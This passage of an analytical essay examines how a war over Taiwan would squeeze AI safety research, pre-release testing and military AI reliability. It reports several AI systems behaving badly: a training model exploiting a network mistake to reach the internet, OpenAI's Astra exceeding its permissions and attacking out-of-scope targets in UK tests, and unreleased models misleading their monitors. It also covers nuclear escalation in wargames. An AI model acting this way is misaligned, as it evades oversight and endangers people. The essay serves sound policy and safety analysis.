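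None of these figures separates safety research from other research. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had at the time to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reports that a few months later Altman, the company's chief executive, described the commitment as at least 20 percent for "safety efforts across the entire company". That much broader category could include routine checks on products. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024, so its alignment researchers had trouble getting chips even while the company was adding them quickly.

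Safety measures outside research use chips too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI said in August 2026 its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute costs. If work that uses 100 chips needs another 20 for monitoring, switching the monitoring off would free a sixth of the total. In a shortage, that would be one of the quickest ways to get more computing power.

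### An example of how the cuts could fall

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute (all numbers here are made up). It uses 60 for inference, 10 for its main training run, 25 for capability experiments and 5 for safety research. The government then takes 20 units for war work, and the lab has to decide where to cut. In the table, "research" means everything except inference.

| | Before | Equal cuts | Inference protected | Inference and main run protected | Safety protected as well |
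|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 60 | 48 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Main training run | 10 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Capability experiments | 25 | 20 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 5 |
| Safety research | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Safety's share of research | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 25% |

A lab would have strong reasons to protect inference, because it brings in revenue and investors may have pulled out. It might also protect the main training run, because a half-finished model is useless. Safety research and capability experiments would then each lose two-thirds of their compute. The search for better methods would slow along with safety research, and only the next model would stay on schedule.

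Keeping safety research at its full compute budget would take another 3.3 units from the experiments. That is a small part of the lab's compute but 40 percent of what the experimenters have left, so they would presumably object.

The cuts would also change what safety researchers study. If a team that had used 1 unit for small models and 4 for frontier models were reduced to 1.7 units, it could keep all its work on small models but would have only 0.7 left for frontier ones. Its research on the most capable systems would fall by about five-sixths, even though its total safety budget fell by two-thirds.

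Real labs may have more room to adjust. If Anthropic lost 20 percent of its compute and kept serving both paying and free users as before, its research compute would shrink by about 30 percent, compared with half in the example. OpenAI splits its compute evenly between research and users, so its research compute would shrink by 40 percent in the same case.

### Whether scarcity would favour safety or efficiency

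A chip shortage would hold back larger training runs the most, while theoretical work and small-model studies could continue almost as before. If capabilities still depend mainly on scale, alignment research would be hurt less than capabilities research.

But a shortage would also reward finding ways to do more with fewer chips, and labs would probably give this work to their best researchers. Safety measures that use extra compute would also be harder to justify.

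Alignment training could become more efficient too. In the test on Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, while the alignment stage of Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, used roughly 300,000 comparisons between answers. The smaller set addressed only ten failures, so it couldn't replace the rest of a lab's alignment work, but it suggests some alignment work needs much less compute than labs now use for it.

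Advocates of a deliberate slowdown want more control over where the freed resources go than a chip shortage would allow. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest that if automated AI research became dangerous enough, governments should encourage labs to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. A chip shortage would take resources from both, and safety would gain only if labs or governments chose to protect it.

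### What Chinese labs show about scarcity

American export controls have kept Chinese labs short of advanced chips since 2022, so those labs are the closest thing to a test case for a chip shortage. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Yet a September 2026 Mozilla report put the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. On either estimate, capabilities can advance quickly with much less compute.

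But Chinese labs have had American models to learn from. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of distilling Claude by extracting more than 13 million exchanges. American labs facing a shortage would have no leader to copy, and would have to use their own compute on experiments that fail. A lab that can skip experiments should spend a larger share of its compute on final training runs, so Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the Chinese labs' spending. MiniMax's share was larger than OpenAI's, but most of the difference disappears if MiniMax's video models are left out, and Zhipu's share was close to OpenAI's.

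China's experience is much weaker evidence that chip scarcity crowds out safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave DeepSeek a failing grade, but it also failed the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, which can both buy advanced chips under export controls. Chinese researchers also published relatively little on safety before the controls began. Between 2017 and 2021, about 1 percent of Chinese AI papers concerned safety, compared with 5 percent of American ones, according to a Georgetown University study described in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

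### Who would be left to do the work

Academics already struggle to pay for the compute that frontier research requires. In a shortage, a university that rents chips would face higher prices and would rarely have a priority order putting it ahead of other customers. It could still do valuable work with the chips it owned. A laboratory with eight H200s could train all 1,601 of the models in the August study in a little over four days. But its agents would need access to a frontier model, which its developer might restrict or reserve for military users.

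People might be scarcer than chips. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a March 2026 estimate by the research firm Glass.ai that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full time on safety. xAI did not respond, and the other three companies called the estimate too low. If it is right, moving 100 safety specialists to war work would take more than a quarter of these companies' safety staff, while moving 100 other employees would take about 1 percent of the rest.

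Labs can reassign people quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and delaying its next major training run by at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. During a war, a lab could move people off safety work just as fast. Alignment researchers know how to make a model misbehave and how to detect it, and a military cyber unit would find those skills useful.

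Some of them might be able to continue their research under military sponsorship. Armies have good reason to want reliable AI. Amodei has similarly argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Three of the ten failures in the August study would matter immediately in military use: following instructions that an enemy had hidden in incoming data, inventing facts, and sounding confident when the evidence was poor. A safety team working on these could probably get chips through a defence programme. It would find it harder to get chips for studying whether a much more capable system might one day turn against its operators, because that research would do little to help win the current war.

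## Whether labs would test new models less before releasing them

In peacetime, a lab's own testers, outside evaluators and government institutes may all check a finished model for faults before the lab decides it is ready for use. American law requires almost none of this testing, so a lab short of chips and safety staff during a war over Taiwan could legally drop most of it.

### What stands between a model and its release

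Labs first check new models internally. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers look for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical, for instance by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended computer systems, needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt work until it has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions.

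OpenAI has since added a safety review before each model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should also have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Anthropic publishes reports on whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and aims to have independent experts review the reports.

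Outside evaluators gained more access in autumn 2026. OpenAI signed agreements that let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire see unreleased models, training data and source code when an evaluation needs them, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they give less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. METR also assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices.

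The US government's own testing depends on the labs' consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models" and invites developers to submit them for review before release (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The order rejects compulsory licensing and approval, according to DeCesare (2026, *What Trump’s Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean*). In August, the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The civilian testing centre, CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing its assessments, according to Head Topics (*U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research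 Amid Leadership Void*).

| Check | Who carries it out | Whether a law requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The lab | The EU requires them for the most powerful general-purpose models; no US federal law does |
| Safety framework | The lab | California and the EU require one, but the lab chooses most of the thresholds |
| Outside evaluation | Organisations such as METR and Apollo | Not in the United States; a voluntary EU code expects it in many cases |
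| US government review | The NSA and CAISSI | No |
| British government review | The UK AI Security Institute | No |

The labs separate their legal duties from their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what Californian and European law require, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. Anthropic also wrote a separate document for California's law, as thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A lab could therefore suspend its own safety rules in an emergency and still comply with the law.

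### Where the rules already bend to competition

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, even if that meant pausing. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the precautions Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone, but it promises to stay in line with them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

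Anthropic argues that if a careful lab stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive precautions or a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it, and that incentive would be much stronger in a war.

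A clause in OpenAI's framework since April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

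The fourth condition limits how far standards could fall, because other labs' safeguards could not become weaker than those of the least careful lab. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts at misuse and a Chinese lab releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 50 percent. OpenAI could lower its safeguards only to 51 percent, and the Chinese lab would gain no new excuse to weaken its own.

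A war would weaken the other three conditions. OpenAI could hardly inspect a Chinese lab's safeguards, so it would have to rely on American intelligence, which might be wrong. In the late 1950s, many American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Secrecy rules might prevent a public announcement. And if the enemy already had a dangerous system, it would be easy to argue that one more added little to the overall risk.

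### What caution achieved in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, while smaller runs continued. It was also reacting to early signs that its coming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had also begun rewriting its safety framework.

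A second stoppage came after a model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network settings on 20 September to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and later built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest case of testing working as intended, because OpenAI found the fault before customers had the model and accepted the commercial loss.

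Anthropic used the delay to its next major training run to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve its successors. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic has not adopted.

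Outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute gave a different result. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated network, with OpenAI's filters against hacking requests switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, on targets outside its assigned task and without being asked. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The more capable model was therefore over four times as likely to go beyond its instructions in this way, though the tests didn't measure how often the released version, which has the filters, would do so.

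The institute's report came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so it could not have delayed the release. The institute also depends on the labs for access to their models. Three days before the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) said that the institute would not get to test the companies' new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model earlier that month.

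InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says pausing set it back against competitors, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other labs kept comparable standards. Its two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If the best Chinese models are six months behind the best American ones, 25 days is about a seventh of the American lead. If a war reduced the lead to two months, the same pauses would use up two-fifths of it. A government that was losing ships in the war might not allow them.

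### How a lab would cut back

A lab could start by making an exception to its own safety policy. OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety group's advice, and Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026. The government could add pressure through the Defense Production Act, because a rated order for a finished model would carry a delivery date. A lab that wanted another month of tests would have to tell officials that it couldn't deliver sooner.

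Classified releases would remove many of the remaining checks. A model that went straight to military networks might never reach the public, so it might never trigger the duties that apply when a company puts a product on the market. European law also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security. Evaluators without a security clearance would have no access, and cleared evaluators might be unable to publish their findings. A wartime order like the June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models could also shut out British government testers.

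A lab might also keep its best models for its own researchers, but this would protect the public less than it seems to. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The same article describes an Axios report in which insiders said some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If those accounts are right, the most capable models already need longer tests than earlier models did.

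Competition has shortened tests before. The Decoder noted 2025 reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes only days with later models, and that one tester found dangerous abilities in GPT-4 only after two months.

Shorter tests mostly miss rare faults. If a model misbehaves in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

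1 − (1 − p)^n

The behaviour that the British institute found occurred in 29.2 percent of runs, so testers would have a 97 percent chance of seeing it in ten runs. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs, they would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance. With a tenth of the time, they could do only 300 runs, and the chance would fall to 26 percent. If a chip shortage also cut their computing power to a tenth, they could do only 30 runs, and the chance would fall to 3 percent. Once the model was handling a million tasks a day, the fault would still occur about 1,000 times a day. These figures overstate the testers' chances if they haven't thought of a situation in which the fault can occur.

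A war would create other work for government testers, as it would for the labs' safety staff. Some of CAISI's employees would be useful to the military. The NSA, which decides which models count as covered, would be busy spying on Chinese networks and defending American ones. It might also want a model with strong hacking abilities as soon as possible, which would make it less strict about whether the model was ready.

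Hurried testing can itself be dangerous. The Hugging Face attack began inside an evaluation, and OpenAI concluded from it that isolating a model from the internet is not enough protection. Stronger isolation takes time and engineers, so a lab in a hurry might skip it. If a model under test then broke into a Chinese government network during a war, Beijing would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

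### Emergency medicines and the burning atmosphere

Governments have relaxed safety tests in emergencies before, most systematically for medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally needs substantial evidence that a drug works before approving it. Since 2004, the agency has also been able to issue an emergency use authorization if a product may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and there is no adequate approved alternative. The first authorization, in 2005, let the Pentagon resume anthrax vaccinations after a judge had stopped its compulsory programme.

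The pandemic produced both good and bad examples of testing in an emergency. In March 2020 the FDA authorized two malaria drugs for Covid-19 on thin evidence, then withdrew the authorization 11 weeks later because the drugs were unlikely to work. For vaccines, the agency insisted on large trials and a median of two months' follow-up, despite pressure to move faster. Even trials as large as Pfizer's, which had more than 40,000 participants, could not reveal very rare side effects. Because American officials kept monitoring the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after its release, they found six cases of an unusual blood clot among nearly seven million doses and paused its use in April 2021.

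Emergency standards for medicines were lower, but an outside agency still applied them and could reverse its decisions. Frontier AI in the United States has no such agency. In June 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory tests for models, like those for aircraft, with a power to block or reverse a release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes testing and auditing among its principles for a new law. If Congress created that power, it could also write the emergency exception in advance, with a lower standard, continued monitoring and an end date. Otherwise, a lab and a defence ministry could agree on a lower standard privately. Withdrawing a model could also prevent less harm than withdrawing a drug, because an enemy that had stolen the model's weights could go on using it.

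War has led to looser rules than the pandemic did. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the FDA let the Pentagon give troops an unapproved pill against nerve gas without their consent. The military kept poor records of who took it, which made it harder to investigate the soldiers' later illnesses.

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of wartime scientists stopping to check for a catastrophe. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The fusion would release more heat, which could spread the reaction around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was practically impossible, because calculations showed that at every temperature the hot gas would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion released it. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later wrote that it would have been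 better to accept Nazi rule than to take a chance on ending humanity.

The calculation is weak evidence that people in a desperate war would accept a delay, because it needed only a few physicists and did not hold up the bomb. The physicists' successors made a serious mistake in 1954, when a hydrogen bomb in the American Castle Bravo test exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

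### Which tests a war might make stricter

An army has good reason to test its equipment, and the June 2026 memorandum on national security AI already requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". Wartime officials would probably demand more proof that a model resists instructions hidden in enemy data, that nobody has tampered with it, and that spies can't steal its weights. They would also care whether it stays within its orders. A commander would also want to know about the fault that reportedly kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market.

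Tests for dangerous abilities might continue but serve a different purpose. In peacetime, a high score on a hacking test is a reason to hold a model back, but a defence ministry at war could treat it as a reason to deploy the model. Labs would probably keep testing whether the public could misuse a model to make biological weapons for as long as the public had access to it, since terrorists would be no less of a threat. Part of that work also needs fewer people than before. Anthropic built an automated system to look for ways around its biological weapons filters. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company judged in October 2026 that the system had met the goal of matching the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses.

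Labs would be most likely to stop running slow tests whose results wouldn't affect the current campaign. These include checks for bias, privacy violations and political persuasion, and long investigations of whether a model hides its intentions or could interfere with the training of its successors. For example, Apollo's work at OpenAI on whether models could secretly act against their developers' intentions takes months and requires access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive information.

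Even a stricter military test could miss this kind of fault. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Head Topics, says earlier tests of AI agents checked only the final result, such as whether the agent had booked a flight, and so missed errors made along the way. If an army judged a model only by whether it found the right targets, it would pass a model that had switched off its own monitoring to find them.

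## Using frontier models in the fighting before their reliability is established

Armed forces fighting over Taiwan could use frontier models before anyone knew how often the models failed. Intelligence officers could use a model to search intercepted messages and satellite images for signs that Chinese ships were loading troops. Targeting staff could ask it to rank missile launchers to strike, and planners could use it to route fuel and ammunition around damaged ports. Cyber units would use models to repair weaknesses in their own networks and break into the enemy's. Commanders might ask one how Beijing would respond to their next move.

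Frontier models are too large to run on a cheap drone, so smaller models would steer the drones, while a frontier model might plan the movements of hundreds of them. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" for an invading fleet. China would try to jam the links between drones and their operators. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that weapons that can choose their own targets could keep working without those links, so jamming would give commanders a strong reason to use them.

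The Pentagon is hurrying to prepare for drone warfare. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in November that the United States had about 500,000 drones, while Ukraine expected to build eight to ten million in 2026 (Hindustan Times, *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. An internal memo calls for it to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

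### What AI did in the Iran war

The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude in the 2026 war with Iran, but officials have published little about what Claude did there or how often it was wrong.

The worst reported error involving military AI was a strike in February that hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Hindustan Times reports that the United States mistook the school for a military target and that its planners had used an AI targeting system. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while the Hindustan Times reports more than 100 deaths, including dozens of children. By November the government had not released the findings of its investigation.

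Without those findings, nobody outside the government can tell how much the AI system contributed. It might have proposed the school as a target, or a person might have chosen the school and used the system only to plan the strike. Either choice could have resulted from outdated records about the building. It is also unclear whether the system included a frontier model. The reports do establish that neither the system nor the people who approved the strike caught the mistake.

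Michael says that American targeting currently relies less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other human-led work. In June a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. But the military's targeting doctrine, revised in April without public disclosure, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", as NDTV reports. It also says that the speed of future wars might require completely autonomous systems. Michael and the official were describing current practice, but the doctrine suggests that a war over Taiwan a few years from now could involve much less human control than the war with Iran.

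### What the rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions and defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every shot.

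The armed services must test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt to defeat the weapons. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get the operator's input before continuing. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the service must test it again. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field.

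In a war, the deputy defence secretary could waive that senior review for an "urgent military need", though Congress now requires the Pentagon to report every waiver. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) also exempts from the review supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, which American forces would expect in a war over Taiwan. The testing rules would still apply in both cases, but fewer people could send back a weapon that had not been tested enough.

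The directive does not cover most uses of frontier models. The table shows how the directive's wording applies to the jobs these models might do in a war over Taiwan.

| Job | Possible result of an error | Whether the directive applies |
|---|---|---|
| Sifting intelligence | Analysts miss a fleet preparing to sail | No |
| Proposing targets | A missile hits a school | To the missile, but probably not to separate software that draws up the list |
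| Planning logistics | Ammunition reaches the wrong port | No |
| Attacking or defending networks | An attack spreads to a hospital or a nuclear command system | No, it excludes cyber capabilities |
| Steering armed drones | A drone hits a neutral ship | Yes |
| Advising commanders | A commander escalates on bad advice | No |

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software used in a strike, from finding the target to hitting it, as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover much of the work in the table.

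President Trump's June memorandum on national security AI ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth against a rushed revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described continuing disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. By early December there had been no public report of a new version. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the requirement for human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but the future of the defence bill that contains it is uncertain.

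The memorandum's testing clauses cover all AI that national security agencies adopt, including the intelligence and planning tools that the directive leaves out. The White House gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and called for a national security test range if Congress funds it. It also told agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay". The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but sets no failure rate above which agencies can't use a model.

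Klare sees the testing clauses as part of a more cautious turn in the administration's policy. The privacy group EPIC points out that the memorandum replaced a Biden-era one whose accompanying framework banned some uses of AI and required minimum precautions for high-impact uses. Agencies therefore have a general duty to test but fewer specific limits on how they may use AI.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, of how closely Pentagon projects follow an earlier set of AI principles. The survey covered officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered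 service. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the survey took place without the added pressure of a war over Taiwan.

### What happened when language models played at war

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 playing the same roles in a fictional US–China crisis. The models broadly agreed with the experts on strategy but differed on many individual actions, and could be more aggressive. When a model simulated a team's discussion, the players agreed with one another far too readily. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. A commander who asked such a model to predict an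 argument among China's leaders would probably have got a poor answer.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, also from 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of one model run eight imaginary countries. Over 14 turns, each copy chose actions from a list that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers tried five models in three starting situations: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some got into arms races. In rare cases, a model used nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which a sensible military would not use as an adviser.

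Those models are long out of date. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The action could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and it did not have to match the signal. Payne included accidents that could make an action more severe than the model had chosen.

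At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. A war over Taiwan could create several deadlines, such as the date when a blockaded Taiwan would run out of fuel, so a model that had seemed cautious in ordinary tests might give very different advice during the war.

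The 95 percent figure is a poor guide to how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real war. Payne's games had no human players for comparison, and the models may have treated them as games, in which nobody dies and the aim is to win. Many stories and strategy books in their training data also describe crises that escalate. Armies are more likely to ask a model for options than to give it command, and its advice would depend on how officers phrased the question.

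Simulations are more useful for finding weaknesses that need further tests. Researchers can replay a crisis many times and change one thing, such as a deadline. They can also compare models. In 2025, CSIS researchers tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios and found that some recommended escalation much more often than others. A military that switched to another company's model during a war could therefore unintentionally change the advice its commanders received.

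### How a model could fail over Taiwan

Any model would have little relevant training data for a war over Taiwan, because no two great powers have fought a large naval war since 1945. Much of the data it receives would also change on the first day of the war, since armed forces keep some radar and radio settings secret until wartime so that an enemy can't prepare for them. A model trained to recognise Chinese warships from their peacetime signals could fail to recognise them in battle.

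China would also try to deceive the models. Inflatable launchers and false radio traffic have long fooled people, and an enemy can deceive software in further ways, such as by hiding instructions to the model in a document it expects American analysts to capture. Gallego also asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had studied the risk that adversaries might cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to deprive the United States of access to foreign bases (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). If American drones killed Japanese fishermen, for example, Tokyo might restrict the use of bases that the United States needs to defend Taiwan.

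The Pentagon relies on human judgment to catch errors like these, but people tend to trust a system that is usually right. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing two British airmen and an American. The crews had little time to question the system's output.

An example with invented figures shows how much the accuracy of a target list depends on the person who checks it. A model examines 10,000 buildings, of which 200 are military. It correctly flags 95 percent of the military buildings and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilian ones. Its list contains 190 military buildings and 98 civilian ones, because civilian buildings far outnumber military ones. A careful reviewer who removes nine-tenths of the errors leaves about ten civilian buildings on the list. A reviewer who trusts the model and removes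 only half leaves 49, so about one approved target in five is civilian.

Careful review also takes time, and the April doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the interval between detecting a target and firing at it. An officer who has to approve 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to find out whether a building has become a school since the records were last updated.

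A model could also exceed its orders, as OpenAI's Astra did when it attacked out-of-scope targets during simulated hacking in British tests. Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber weapons. If a model told to disable a port's computers also got into a network that China uses to control nuclear weapons, Chinese officers might think the United States was preparing a first strike.

The two sides' systems could also escalate in response to each other, even if neither malfunctioned. This happened harmlessly on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers' programs set the price of a biology book based on each other's prices. One charged slightly less than its rival and the other about 27 percent more, so the price rose with every round until it passed $23 million. In the Taiwan Strait, an American program might move drones closer whenever Chinese ships spread out, and a Chinese program might spread the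 ships out further whenever the drones approached. Commanders on each side could interpret the other's moves as preparation for an attack. Neither country could test how the two systems interact beforehand, because neither would have the other's software.

### A torpedo that nobody had tested properly

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had barely tested with live warheads. It had tested the torpedo's secret magnetic exploder live only twice, in 1926, and one of those tests failed. Torpedoes were expensive, so the navy practiced with dummy warheads. Because these were lighter than real ones, practice shots didn't reveal that an armed torpedo ran too deep.

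After the war began in December 1941, submarine captains repeatedly reported that torpedoes hit without exploding, and the navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the crews. In June 1942 officers in Australia fired torpedoes through a fishing net and found that they ran about 11 feet (3.4 metres) deeper than their settings. Once crews corrected the depth, it became clearer that the magnetic exploder was unreliable too. Commanders in the Pacific had it switched off in mid-1943, then discovered that the ordinary contact exploder often jammed in a direct hit. The navy did not fix the contact exploder until autumn 1943, nearly two years into the war.

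An army could make the same mistakes with AI. A model that does well in a controlled exercise may fail when it has to work with jammed signals and forged documents, much as the torpedo failed once it carried a real warhead. Faults can also hide one another. Software engineers can correct an error much faster than the navy could rebuild a torpedo, but only if someone notices it. An analyst may never find out that a model left out a crucial message, whereas a captain knew that his target was still afloat.

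The comparison also understates the danger because a dud torpedo usually leaves the enemy unharmed, while a targeting or hacking system that fails can kill civilians or attack something its operators meant to leave alone.

### The case for using models early

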